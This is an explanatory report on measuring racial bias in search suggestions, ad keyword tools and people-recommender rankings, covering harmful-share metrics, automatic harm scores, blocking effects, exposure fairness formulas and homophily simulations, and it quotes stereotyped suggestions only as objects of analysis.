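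The two measures allow four combinations, since a system may return many or few suggestions about a group, and a small or large share of them may be harmful. The worst combination for a user who wants to learn about the group is a few suggestions that are mostly harmful, because the user has little else to choose from.

The number of harmful suggestions about a group is the total number of suggestions about it multiplied by the share that are harmful, so the number and the share can rank groups differently. Suppose a system returns 100 suggestions about group A, of which 10 are harmful, and 10 about group B, of which five are harmful. Group A has twice as many harmful suggestions, but its harmful share is 10%, compared with 50% for group B. The number measures how much harmful material the platform puts out, while the share is closer to the impression a user gets from looking up the group.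 An auditor who reports only the number can make a group with almost no suggestions look well treated.

### Harmful themes in the YouTube audit

Ha and colleagues sorted 217 suggestions into 13 themes but did not mark each one as harmful or harmless. Four of the themes consist mainly of unflattering stereotypes: personal hygiene, financial ability (where every suggestion is about a lack of money), aggression, and inappropriate behaviour, such as laziness or laughing at the wrong moment. These four themes contain 25 suggestions, 23 from queries about Black people and two from queries about Asian people.

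| Group | Suggestions in all themes | In the four harmful themes | Harmful share | Harmful if ethnic humour counts | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98 | 0 | 0% | 6 | 6% |
| Black | 87 | 23 | 26% | 28 | 32% |
| Asian | 28 | 2 | 7% | 19 | 68% |
| Hispanic | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The numbers of suggestions about White and Black people are almost equal, but about a quarter of those about Black people fall into the four harmful themes, compared with none of those about White people.

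The result for Asian people depends on whether an auditor counts ethnic jokes as harmful. Ha and colleagues put 17 of the 28 suggestions about Asian people, including "when an asian is bad at maths", in a separate theme for ethnic humour, meaning humour that runs down a group's supposed traits. Counting this theme as harmful raises the Asian share from 7% to 68%, about twice the Black share, although the number of harmful suggestions is still higher for Black people. Each of the four racial groups then falls into a different combination of visibility and harm, with Asian people in the worst one. Most of the joke suggestions lead to videos by the comedian Steven He, and an auditor could reasonably leave out a comedian's jokes about his own background. Ha and colleagues think the videos are still harmful, because they portray Asian people as alien and support the "model minority" myth of a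 uniformly successful group.

Themes are only a rough guide to harm, since they describe what a suggestion is about. "White people can't dance" and "black people can't name one african country" are negative stereotypes, but the researchers filed them under talent and intellectual ability, which are not among the four harmful themes. Ha and colleagues say that negative stereotypes of White people were less frequent than those of minorities, but they give no count. The 0% for White people therefore means only that none of their 98 suggestions concerned dirt, poverty, violence or bad manners.

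The hygiene theme is the most doubtful of the four. Four of its six suggestions are about how often a Black man or woman should wash their hair, how often a Black man should wash his beard, and whether he should shave every day. Ha and colleagues accept that Black people may have typed these questions themselves to find out how to care for textured hair. One of the top videos for the hair question fits this explanation, since it offers advice on preventing white flakes. But they also point out that only queries about Black people brought up hygiene questions, and that Americans once justified segregation by claiming that dark skin was unclean. Knowing who typed the questions would help settle the matter, but only YouTube could know that.

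An auditor can check how much the share depends on doubtful cases by counting them as harmless. Doing this for the four grooming questions lowers it from 26% to 22%. The auditor could also do it for the four financial suggestions, which lead to videos that reject the idea that Black people are poor, and for "every black man should have a latte", a comedian's joke about looking harmless to the police. That leaves 14 of 87 counted as harmful, or 16%. The gap between Black and White people is smaller on this count but still large.

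The zero for Hispanic people is weak evidence that YouTube's suggestions about them are harmless, because it rests on only four suggestions. Even if a quarter of everything YouTube could suggest about them fell into the harmful themes, four suggestions picked at random would include no harmful ones about 32% of the time. These four are what remained of ten suggestions after coding. One of them was "is there a hispanic disney princess", which the researchers read as frustration at the lack of Hispanic characters on screen. YouTube rarely shows suggestions to users who look up Hispanic people, which is the main reason those users are unlikely to see an insulting one.

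### Pornographic keywords for "Black girls"

Google's Keyword Planner returned 435 suggestions for "Black girls", and Google's filter flagged 203 of them (47%) as adult. That share is a minimum, because one of the terms that passed the filter consisted of the names of a porn actress and a production company. For "White girls" the tool returned no suggestions, so the harmful share is undefined rather than zero.

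The Markup tested eight phrases, covering girls and boys in four groups. Most of the suggestions for Black, Latina and Asian girls were pornographic, and so were most of those for boys of the same ethnicities. "White girls" and "White boys" returned no suggestions. A company selling school bags to Black teenagers would therefore have gained little from a list of 435 terms. The useful measure for such a company is the number of harmless suggestions, which was at most 232 and probably far lower.

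Google's spokesperson, Suzanne Blackburn, called the language offensive and said the company was looking into how to prevent a repeat. She added that Google would not necessarily have approved an ad that used one of the suggested terms. That is a fair point about the ads, but the suggestions still presented "Black girls" to advertisers mainly as a category of pornography. She also agreed that cultural biases can become part of Google's products, because the products constantly take in web data.

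### Baker and Potts on Google's questions

The share of harmful suggestions also needs a baseline, as an older study of Google shows. For *Why do white people have thin lips*, Baker and Potts sorted 2,690 Google questions about 12 groups. Baker's post about the study's newspaper coverage, *In the press*, names male, Black and gay people as the groups with the most negative stereotypes. Questions about Muslims and Jewish people tended to concern their appearance or behaviour, and questions about White people their sexual attitudes. Unlike Baker, Ha and colleagues put Muslims and Jewish people among the most negatively stereotyped groups in their summary of the study.

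Baker and Potts's control category, "people", complicates this ranking. It drew the largest proportion of negative questions of all, mostly about why people do hurtful things, according to Cision's *Don't be Evil?*, a press release for the paper. Some of the negativity must therefore come from the wording of the question. A negative question is also not always a negative stereotype. Asking why people lie, for example, singles out no group.

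An auditor should therefore compare each group's harmful share with the share for a neutral word such as "people", using the same wording. The YouTube audit has no such control.

### Ways of scoring harm

Ha and colleagues, like Baker and Potts, classified the suggestions by reading them. People can recognise that "black people can't hear smoke detectors" refers to a meme about being too lazy to change a battery, which a program could easily miss. But reading takes time, and the coders' own views can influence the results. Two of the YouTube researchers agreed on their codes together in real time, so there are no independent readings for an outsider to compare. In a larger audit, one person could code the suggestions without seeing which query produced them, and another could repeat part of the work.

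Auditors with thousands of texts to assess usually use software. In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers applied three automatic scores to the same chatbot responses. Toxicity measures how hateful, abusive or disrespectful a text is, sentiment measures how positive or negative its wording is overall, and regard measures how favourably it treats the group it mentions.

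Of the three scores, the toxicity score detects the fewest problems. Without a safety prompt, the toxicity software flagged between 0 and 12 responses for six of the seven chatbots, and 162 for Falcon. Leidinger and Rogers added the other two scores because toxicity captures only the most jarring responses. Many YouTube suggestions would probably also pass a toxicity test. For example, "Black man cannot own g wagon", which refers to an expensive car, contains no insulting word.

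Many researchers have scored toxicity with Perspective API, a free Google service that will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody can use it to rescore old suggestions or score new ones for comparison, so auditors should keep the full text of every suggestion as well as its score.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score the sentiment of Google's and Baidu's suggestions. The weakness of sentiment scores is that they rate the words and not the attitude to the group. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a paper on bias in language models, gives the example "The man worked as a pimp", which sentiment software often rates as neutral although it puts the man in a bad light. To address this, *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), by Sheng and colleagues, introduced a measure called regard. They had people label sentences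 that language models had written about different groups as positive, neutral or negative towards the group, and then trained software on the labels.

Sentiment, regard and toxicity scores can rank the same systems differently. In Leidinger and Rogers' test of seven chatbots, Llama-2 came second for sentiment but fourth for regard. Sailor came second for regard but gave more toxic responses than any other chatbot except Falcon. An auditor comparing racial groups could likewise find that one group fares worst by sentiment and another by regard. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) notes that sentiment and regard agree well for some kinds of prompt and differ greatly for others, and that Sheng and colleagues recommend reporting both.

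Regard is also coarse, because it has only three main values. *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation* (2020) points out that regard rates as positive both a sentence calling someone the most powerful man on Earth and one about a person's love of books. Working as a nurse and working as a doctor also both count as positive. A system could therefore get the same score for suggesting that one group sings well as for suggesting that another runs countries. The model minority stereotype raises a similar problem, since "are asians smarter" is favourable to Asian people but still a stereotype.

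Classifiers can also give a text a worse score merely because it names a certain group, a known problem that Leidinger and Rogers warn about. In an audit of racial groups, this error would look like a real gap between the groups. An auditor can detect it by putting each group's name in turn into a harmless suggestion, such as a question about washing hair, and scoring every version. If the scores differ, part of any gap between the groups comes from the software.

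Automatic scores need a baseline, just as human coding does. *Dialect vs Demographics* takes the probability that a language model's biographical text is negative and subtracts the same probability for a Wikipedia text on the same subject. If the model's text scores 0.40 and the Wikipedia text 0.30, the gap is 0.10. This keeps a grim but accurate history from counting as bias. For search suggestions, the scores for "people" could serve as the baseline.

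None of these scores covers the videos a user sees after clicking a suggestion. Ha and colleagues found that these videos sometimes contradict the suggestion. For example, one result for questions about Black people's skin, such as whether they can blush, shows a Black creator applying blush. The videos can also be worse than the suggestion. "Asian men are bitter" led to videos with titles like "Asian men are least desired", and "black man can't say beginning" led to a video that mocks a South African president for stumbling over a word.

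The same is largely true of web pages. *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’*, a post by Amanda Potts for CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University, describes how the linguist Nic Subtirelu read the results for one of Google's suggested questions, "why do black people have big lips". He found some white supremacist material, but most of the pages he read offered explanations from evolutionary biology, and many acknowledged that the question overgeneralised. He looked at only one sample search, and academics would not have considered the sources credible.

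Auditors should score the suggestion and the linked content separately, because they reach different numbers of people. Everyone who types the query can read up to ten suggestions, but each person clicks on one at most. A video that rebuts "black woman can't buy a dress" therefore doesn't reach the many users who read the suggestion without clicking on it. Ha and colleagues similarly conclude that creators' attempts to dismantle stereotypes often become visible only after someone has watched the video.

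All these methods measure texts, not how much the texts harm readers. Potts stresses that she and Baker did not study how people react to the questions, and she objects to a newspaper headline about whether Google was making people racist. Their argument was closer to the reverse, that users had taught Google their stereotypes. Other researchers have tested the effect on readers. Leidinger told Hendrix and Rand about an experiment in which reading stereotypical autocomplete suggestions led people to rate male and female applicants differently. The experiment concerned gender, so it does not show how large the effect would be for race.

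### What blocking does to both measures

Blocking harmful suggestions about a group also makes the group less visible. If YouTube had removed the 23 suggestions about Black people in the four harmful themes, the harmful share would have fallen to zero, and the total would have dropped from 87 to 64. Black people would then have had 65% as many suggestions as White people, down from 89%. Other suggestions might have filled some of the gaps, but only for queries with more candidates than the list can show.

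Companies often block far more than the harmful items, as Google did when it emptied the Keyword Planner's lists for every race or ethnicity combined with "girls" or "boys". Google had earlier blocked all results for gorillas after its photo service labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. In The Markup's *Can Big Tech Fix Its Racist Algorithms?* (2020), the researcher Ali Alkhatib says the Keyword Planner case shows that Google had only covered up the surface problem and that its algorithm had learned nothing.

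The effect is clearest in a tool that helps advertisers find YouTube videos for their ads. The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) describes a test of 62 social and racial justice terms, which reporters compiled with the help of advocacy groups. Google blocked about a third of them, including "Black Lives Matter" and "Black power", but offered videos for "White lives matter" and "White power". After the reporters shared their findings, Google blocked those two phrases. It also blocked more of the justice terms, including "Black excellence" and "Black in Tech", which raised the share blocked to over 80%.

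Google had thus removed the contrast between the slogans while making videos about Black people harder for advertisers to find. The blocked videos included a song, news reports and a guide to saying "Black Lives Matter" in 32 languages. Since YouTube shares advertising revenue with eligible creators, the block may also have cost some of them money. The block also failed to keep out hostile material. Searching for "BlackLivesMatter" without spaces still returned results, and the first channel listed belonged to Steven Crowder, a right-wing commentator whom YouTube had previously barred from running ads because of homophobic statements.

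Measuring only the gap between groups can make this kind of blocking look like progress. Google at first blocked "Muslim fashion" but allowed "Christian fashion". After The Markup began asking experts about the difference, Google blocked the word "fashion" alongside Muslim, Christian, Jewish and Buddhist. This closed the gap between the religions, but only because advertisers could no longer search for any of these phrases, so it is important to report each group's volume as well.

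Blocking can also be hard to detect. The Markup could at first tell blocked terms from terms without videos because the tool's code responded differently to blocked words than to random strings of letters. For the terms that Google blocked later, the response was the same as for gibberish. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) reports that Google's spokesperson confirmed the company blocks some words in this tool and did not dispute the method, but would not answer questions about it. Google's advertising policy prohibits advertisers from targeting people by identity or belief, partly because they could use such categories to stigmatise someone.

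A perfect harm score can be a sign that a system blocks suggestions about a group. Choenni and colleagues collected about 2,000 stereotypes from three search engines and found none about LGBTQ+ people. Judged by this result alone, LGBTQ+ people would be the best-treated group in the data.

Platforms can also reduce harm by replacing suggestions. After Noble's criticism in 2012, Google changed its search results for "Black girls", and by 2020 the search brought up non-profits such as Black Girls Code. This lowered the share of harmful results without emptying the page. Leidinger and Rogers report that for sensitive queries, Google's autocomplete sometimes shows positive suggestions where DuckDuckGo's tends to show none. The drawback of replacement is that the list then reflects what the company wants people to ask about a group. It may still be the better choice for groups with few suggestions,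 since blocking hurts them most.

Shagun Jhaver interviewed 20 regular users of search engines for a 2026 study that Information Matters summarises. They broadly agreed that platforms should remove at least clearly inappropriate suggestions, such as those that lead to illegal content, and many also mentioned stereotypes about identity groups. They expected stricter moderation from search engines than from social media. But they saw moderation as a compromise between good information and access to diverse viewpoints, and found it hard to say how a company should balance the two. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each concern is among users.

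All 20 of Jhaver's participants said that the buttons for reporting a suggestion were hard to find. In 2013, Baker and Potts had proposed that Google let users report suggestions and remove or hide any that drew enough complaints. Reporting reduces a group's visibility less than blocking whole phrases does, provided the platform checks the reports. Otherwise, an organised campaign could use them to remove harmless suggestions. Jhaver's participants also wanted to know what happened to their reports, to see the sources of suggestions, and to have personal tools such as word filters. A personal filter leaves the suggestions in place for everyone else, so the group stays visible. But it mainly protects people who already find the stereotypes offensive, because those who believe them have little reason to turn it on.

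## Exposure in ranked lists and people recommendations

Output volume and the harmful share both give an item the same weight whether it is first or tenth on a list. This causes only a small error with ten short search suggestions, which a user can read at a glance. On a panel of recommended people, however, users give most of their attention to the top few names, and that attention can bring followers, customers or job interviews. Two groups can therefore fill the same number of places but get very different amounts of attention and opportunity.

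### Adding up position weights

A group's exposure is the sum of the weights of the positions its members hold. A common weight for rank r is 1/log2(1 + r), which Haak and Schaer used for politicians' search suggestions.

Suppose the system fills a ten-place panel with five people from group A and five from group B, and lists everyone from group A first.

| Group | Ranks | Position weights | Exposure | Share |
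|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 5 | 1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39 | 2.95 | 65% |
| B | 6 to 10 | 0.36 + 0.33 + 0.32 + 0.30 + 0.29 | 1.60 | 35% |

The groups are equal in number, but group A gets almost twice as much exposure. Alternating the groups, starting with someone from group A, would still give group A 55% of the exposure. The system can make the split exactly even by varying the order, for example by showing group A first to half of the users and group B first to the other half.

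These percentages depend on the weights. Logarithmic weights assume that people read fairly far down the list. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* instead multiplies the weight by a constant "patience" factor at each step down the list. With a factor of 0.9, group A's share is 63%, close to the logarithmic result. With 0.5, the value in that paper's experiments, it is 97%. Outside auditors, unlike platforms, can't experiment with the order of the list to find out how far users read, so they should report results under several sets of weights.

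*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites research showing that an item that looks different from its neighbours can draw more attention than its position alone would predict. In a panel of suggested accounts, that could be an account with a bright badge.

### What a fair ranking requires

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, show how a small difference in relevance can become a large difference in exposure. In their example, a job site ranks three men and three women for a software job. Each applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find them suitable: 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 for the men, and 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 for the women. Ranking by relevance puts all the men first. Singh and Joachims say that the women get 30% less exposure, but under their own position weights the women get 45% less (1.17 against 2.13).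 The 30% is close to the gap between the two groups' shares of total exposure, 64% and 36%.

Their remedy lets the system show different orders at different times. If P(i, j) is the probability that person i appears at rank j, and v(j) is the weight of that rank, then

Exposure(i) = P(i, 1) × v(1) + P(i, 2) × v(2) + … + P(i, N) × v(N).

Singh and Joachims then define a group's exposure as the average of its members' exposure, not the sum. They write U for a group's average relevance and CTR for its average expected clicks, where a person's expected clicks are their exposure multiplied by their relevance. They use these quantities to build three alternative rules, which the table applies to a case where everyone in group A has a relevance of 0.8 and everyone in group B has 0.4.

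| Rule | Requirement | Exposure per person, A to B | Clicks per person, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Exposure(A) = Exposure(B) | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Disparate treatment | Exposure(A)/U(A) = Exposure(B)/U(B) | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Disparate impact | CTR(A)/U(A) = CTR(B)/U(B) | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Despite their names, these are not legal tests. Demographic parity ignores relevance. If the women in the job example had relevances of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the ranking would be the same, with an unsuitable applicant in roughly every other place. Disparate treatment makes exposure proportional to relevance, but this makes the gap in clicks larger than the gap in relevance, because users see the less relevant people less often and click on them less often when they see them. Disparate impact makes clicks proportional to relevance. It matches demographic parity in the table only because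 the members of each group are equally relevant. When relevance varies within a group, it gives more weight to the exposure of the more relevant members.

No single ranking can treat every individual fairly, because only one person can come first. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, therefore add up attention over a series of rankings, which they call amortizing it. If A(i) is the total attention that person i receives over the series and R(i) is their total relevance, then A(i)/R(i) should be the same for everyone. They measure the departure from this ideal as

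Unfairness = |A(1) − R(1)| + |A(2) − R(2)| + … + |A(n) − R(n)|.

Suppose two equally relevant people compete for two places, and the top place gets 70% of the attention. After ten rankings in the same order, their attention totals are 7 and 3, while their relevance totals are 5 each, so the unfairness is 4. If they swap places after each ranking, the unfairness is zero.

A system that meets this standard for every individual also meets it for every group. But when the total is above zero, it could be the same whether the people who get too little attention are a random mix or all belong to one racial group. An auditor interested in race would have to keep the plus and minus signs and add up the gaps separately for each group.

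*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* raises another objection to adding up attention across different searches. A system could make up for attention that someone missed in one search by placing them high in another, where they are less suitable. The paper therefore considers one query at a time and averages over many repetitions of it. Its principle is that equally relevant items should get equal exposure on average, and its measure is the squared error

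Error = (e(1) − t(1))² + (e(2) − t(2))² + … + (e(n) − t(n))²,

where e is the exposure an item actually gets on average and t is its target. With two relevant accounts and a patience factor of 0.5, the top two positions have weights of 1 and 0.5, so each account's target is 0.75. A system that always shows them in the same order has an error of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. One that picks the order at random each time has an error of zero. To compare groups, the paper adds up the exposure of each group's members and sets the totals against a benchmark, such as equal or population shares.

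*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) adapts expected exposure to recommender systems using a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The separate rows matter for racial groups because a group's members may get a fair total exposure while appearing almost only to one another, which an average over all users would not show.

### Group size, merit and past bias

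When groups differ in size, equal total exposure and equal average exposure per member require different allocations. Suppose a system chooses from 100 equally suitable accounts, 80 from group A and 20 from group B. Equal averages would give group B 20% of the exposure, while equal totals would give it 50%, or four times as much per account as group A.

Tying exposure to merit avoids both results by taking each person's relevance into account. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, describes the underlying value judgement that items should get only as much exposure as they "deserve" based on their relevance. It also describes a later method by Singh and Joachims that prevents a more relevant person from getting more exposure per unit of relevance than a less relevant one, but allows the reverse.

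The weak point is the relevance score, which systems usually estimate from past behaviour such as clicks. Those clicks depend on whom earlier users saw and on those users' prejudices. Singh and Joachims mention that the relevance gap of 0.03 in the job example may come from 3% of employers being biased against women. If so, ranking by relevance gives women 45% less exposure because of a few employers' prejudice. Their disparate treatment rule would reduce that loss to about 4%, but it could not remove the rest because it uses the biased scores to measure merit.

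Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone the same attention, regardless of relevance, when relevance scores are probably biased and nobody can correct them with confidence. They recommend the same for lists that don't answer a query, such as the candidates on an election website. The case for equal attention is fairly strong for suggestions of people to follow, where relevance mostly means how likely the user is to accept the suggestion. If users prefer accounts of their own race, a system that counts this preference as relevance will reproduce it.

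### How people recommenders can shrink a minority's visibility

People recommenders learn from existing connections, so a group's visibility depends partly on who already follows whom. *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically that a minority's visibility depends on its relative size and on homophily, the tendency to link with one's own group.

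To see how this affects recommendations, suppose a minority makes up 30% of users, everyone follows the same number of accounts, and the system recommends accounts followed by the people a user follows.

| Network | Minority's follows that go to the minority | Majority's follows that go to the minority | Minority's share of all follows | Minority's share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
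| Majority keeps to itself | 60% | 10% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Minority keeps to itself | 80% | 30% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Minority follows the majority | 10% | 30% | 24% | 25.2% |

In the top row, 90% of the accounts a majority user follows belong to the majority, and 10% of the accounts that those accounts follow belong to the minority. The other 10% belong to the minority, and 60% of the accounts they follow are also in the minority. The minority's share of the majority user's recommendations is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 15%. The same calculation for a minority user gives 40%, and the average over all users is 22.5%, below the minority's 30% share of users. In the middle row, the majority has no preference and the minority prefers its own members, so the recommendations favour the minority. Homophily can therefore help or harm a minority, depending on which group has more of it.

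Popularity feedback adds to these effects, because a recommended account gains followers, which makes the system more likely to recommend it again. If the best-known accounts belong mostly to the majority, this feedback favours the majority even when each recommendation ignores race. *Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature in which the most popular users gained substantially more than the average user. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), adds that networks reflect past constraints and social divisions. Systems that aim only for accuracy can therefore concentrate visibility further and push out groups that are already marginalised.

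### Simulations of people recommenders

Most evidence about these mechanisms comes from simulations, and none of the simulations described here divides people by race. In *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities*, Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues (2020) studied real social networks divided by gender or age, and then artificial ones. The effect on the minority depended largely on how strongly members of each group tended to connect with one another.

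That study covered a single round of recommendations. For *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds to let feedback build up. They began with 500,000 users of the Spanish social network Tuenti and split them at age 16 into two groups, the smaller with 30% of users. They then relabelled some users and rewired some links to create networks with different group sizes and levels of homophily. In each round, a random fifth of the users received three recommendations each and accepted one on average, and the accepted links were added to the network for the next round.

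The study compared four recommenders. One picked friends of friends at random. Adamic-Adar favours accounts that share connections with the user, but gives less weight to shared connections that are very popular. SALSA, which underlies Twitter's "Who to Follow", uses random walks through the network. ALS, a form of collaborative filtering, bases its recommendations on patterns in who follows whom.

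Under all four algorithms, a homophilic minority received a larger share of recommendations than its share of users. The effect was much stronger with ALS and SALSA. With ALS, most of the gain came in the early rounds, while with SALSA it was still growing after 20 rounds. A minority whose members mostly linked to the majority received slightly less than its share. According to the paper's conclusions, homophily affects how fast the gap grows and group size affects how large it gets. The paper's description of its charts reverses these roles, so it is safer to conclude only that both affect the gap.

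With a homophilic minority of 10%, the best-connected 1% of the minority received more than three-quarters of its exposure after only five rounds. The group's total exposure rose, but nearly all its members became harder to find. An auditor who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the minority was treated well.

Ferrara and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions on artificial networks of 1,000 accounts, again with a minority of 30% in most runs. They varied each group's homophily separately across 11 levels. In each of 30 rounds, every account gained one recommended link and a random link disappeared, which kept the number of links constant. They measured the minority's share of the top 10% of accounts by PageRank, which rates an account as important if important accounts link to it.

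Three of the five recommenders follow paths through the network: personalised PageRank, a simple friends-of-friends rule, and the method behind "Who to Follow". A fourth, common-followed, recommends people who follow the same accounts as the user. The fifth, Node2Vec, uses machine learning to place accounts with similar surroundings close together and recommends those nearest the user.

| Condition | Fabbri and colleagues: minority's share of recommendations | Ferrara and colleagues: minority's share of the top 10% |
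|---|---|---|
| Both groups link mainly to the other group | Not tested | Falls under all five |
| Only the minority is homophilic | Rises, with a neutral majority | Little change under the path-based methods, sharp fall under common-followed |
| Only the majority is homophilic | Not tested | Little change, except under common-followed |
| Both homophilic to the same degree | Not tested | Falls under the path-based methods, rises under common-followed and Node2Vec for larger minorities |
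| Both homophilic, the minority more so | Rises | Can rise under the path-based methods |

The studies agree in the bottom row, where their conditions are most similar. A minority can gain from recommendations when its members have stronger ties to each other than members of the majority do. When the ties are equally strong, the larger group has the advantage under the path-based methods. Some of the other differences arise from how the studies measure visibility. Fabbri and colleagues count recommendations without weighting them by position, whereas Ferrara and colleagues look only at the top of the network, which is harder for a small group to reach.

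All the recommenders Ferrara and colleagues studied, except Node2Vec, made the distribution of followers more unequal. Node2Vec made it more equal and changed the minority's visibility least, so the choice of algorithm matters as well as the network. When the majority linked mainly to the minority, smaller minorities generally lost more visibility than larger ones. They did not check these results against real data, and removing links at random is a crude model of how people unfollow one another.

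Homophily also affects recommendations that people make themselves. On Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, users can publish "starter packs", lists of accounts for newcomers to follow together. In *Who Belongs Together?*, Adleyba and Varol (2026) studied 2,718 packs with about 145,000 accounts. They cite earlier research that traced up to 43% of daily follows to packs at their peak. Packs tended to contain accounts that posted about the same things as the pack's creator. Their demographic resemblance to the creator, inferred with software, varied by attribute and topic. Having people instead of an algorithm make recommendations would therefore not necessarily make them more even.

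### Feeds and the visibility of creators

In feeds, a creator's visibility depends on both the ranking rule and the network. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, simulated 1,000 users of a social platform for 30 days. All users behaved alike, so differences in visibility could not come from talent or effort. When the feed ranked posts from the whole platform by popularity, only 29% of creators had their posts shown to anyone. Nearly all creators were shown when the feed was in order of time or recommended posts liked by similar users.

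When a popularity-ranked feed gave priority to accounts the user already followed, almost every creator reached somebody, but visibility shifted to the best-connected creators. Creators in the top 5% by number of connections reached a share of users up to about 40 percentage points larger than under a chronological feed with the same priority for followed accounts. This shift did not occur when popularity ranking covered the whole platform, where early luck mattered more. Users reacted to posts at random, yet a post's reactions in its first two hours almost perfectly predicted its later exposure.

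The simulation contains no demographic groups. Its results would matter for race if members of a racial group had fewer connections on average, because a popularity-based feed of followed accounts would then widen the gap. But the patterns depend on scale, since in larger simulated networks, giving priority to followed accounts no longer softened the concentration that popularity ranking causes. Morini and colleagues also warn against blaming the recommender alone for inequalities on real platforms, where its effects mix with those of the network.

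### Changing the order

Several remedies change the order of recommendations. Singh and Joachims calculate the most useful mix of rankings that satisfies a chosen fairness rule, then show each ranking with its calculated probability. In the job example, demographic parity lowered the ranking's usefulness score from 3.819 to 3.803, or 0.4%. The loss is small because the applicants are almost equally suitable. They recommend always showing the same user the same order, which is less confusing. An auditor with one account would then see a fixed list and could wrongly conclude that the platform never varies it.

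Before showing each new ranking, the method by Biega and colleagues moves up people who have received too little attention so far, while keeping the loss in ranking quality within a set limit. At the strictest limit, it may only swap people with equal scores.

*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* finds that shuffling items based on their relevance scores balances relevance and equal exposure better than swapping them without regard to relevance. Training a ranking model to equalise exposure between groups also raised its summary score for that balance from about 0.11 to 0.18. The groups were web pages with low, medium and high link-based importance scores, which stood in for demographic groups.

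Another remedy applies to new creators, before anyone has followers. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, assume that users agree on who is better and follow a new creator only if that creator is better than everyone they already follow. The first creator a user sees therefore has an advantage, because the user has nobody to compare them with. The remedy is to show every pair of creators in both orders, with equal numbers of users seeing each order. Three creators form six ordered pairs. If one user sees each pair, the best creator gets four followers, the next three and the weakest two, so follower counts match the quality ranking.

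In simulations with the method, each creator got a fair result in at least 80% of runs. The minimum was 57% under ordinary popularity-based recommendation and 58% under random recommendation. The third-best creator's result, for example, was fair if no more than two others had more followers. The method did not reduce user satisfaction, but it needs many more users when their choices are noisy. By the paper's formula, about 22 users must see each ordered pair if 90% of choices reflect real quality, but 1,480 if only 60% do.

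Jaoua and colleagues aim for fairness between individual creators and do not test fairness between groups. They also assume that users agree on quality. If many users rate creators of one race lower because of prejudice, the method will reproduce that prejudice in the follower counts. In a test on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the method helped less when the platform's history was already skewed, as it is on any large social network today.

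### Users who see nobody from a group

For a feed or a panel of people, the equivalent of the empty-query share is the share of users or sessions that see nobody from a group. This share can differ even when the group's total exposure is the same. For example, if a group fills 10% of the places in ten-place panels, every panel might include one member, or 10% of users might see only members of the group while the other 90% see none.

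Auditors should compare the share of users who see nobody from a group with the share that chance would produce. If each of ten places independently has a 10% chance of going to the group, 35% of users (0.9¹⁰) would see nobody from it. For a group with a 2% chance, the figure is 82%, even though the system does nothing to exclude it. A large share of such users is therefore evidence of unfair treatment only if it clearly exceeds the chance figure.

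Homophily can push the share of users who see no minority account well above chance. In the network where majority users connect mostly with each other, minority accounts make up 15% of the recommendations to majority users and 40% of those to minority users. In a list of ten recommendations, each chosen independently, about 20% of majority users and fewer than 1% of minority users would see no minority account. If minority accounts made up 30% of everyone's recommendations, about 3% of users would see none. An auditor should report these figures separately for each group of users, since an average would hide how rarely some majority users come across minority accounts.

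Morini and colleagues use a related measure, the share of users who see at least one post by a given creator. Adding up this share across a group's creators would overstate the group's reach, because the same users may see several of them. To measure the group's reach, the auditor has to check whether each user's list includes at least one member of the group, which requires knowing the race of the people on it. The auditor must also decide how far down the list to look. If majority users in the same example read only the top three places, 61% of them would see nobody from the minority.

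## Evidence on race in social media feeds

Controlled measurements of race in social media feeds are rare, and most of the evidence comes from informal tests and from creators who say they have lost reach. This is partly because an auditor must first decide which of the people in a feed's videos or accounts are Black, White, Asian or Hispanic. Audits of search suggestions avoid this step because the auditor types the group's name, so each result is already tied to a group.

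### Assigning race to the people shown

The simplest way to learn users' race is to ask them, but few answer. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), who work at LinkedIn, report in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* that the company knows the race or ethnicity of about 6% of its American members from a voluntary survey. Members who answer also differ from those who don't, and LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the corrected figures showed which group was worse off, but not reliably by how much.

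Outside auditors don't have these survey answers, but human coders can record a creator's perceived race from photos and names. Perceived race may differ from how the creator identifies. It may still be the better measure if the auditor suspects that viewers are prejudiced, because viewers also judge by what they see. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, mention that the rental site Airbnb has people label perceived race from names and photos when it studies discrimination among its users.

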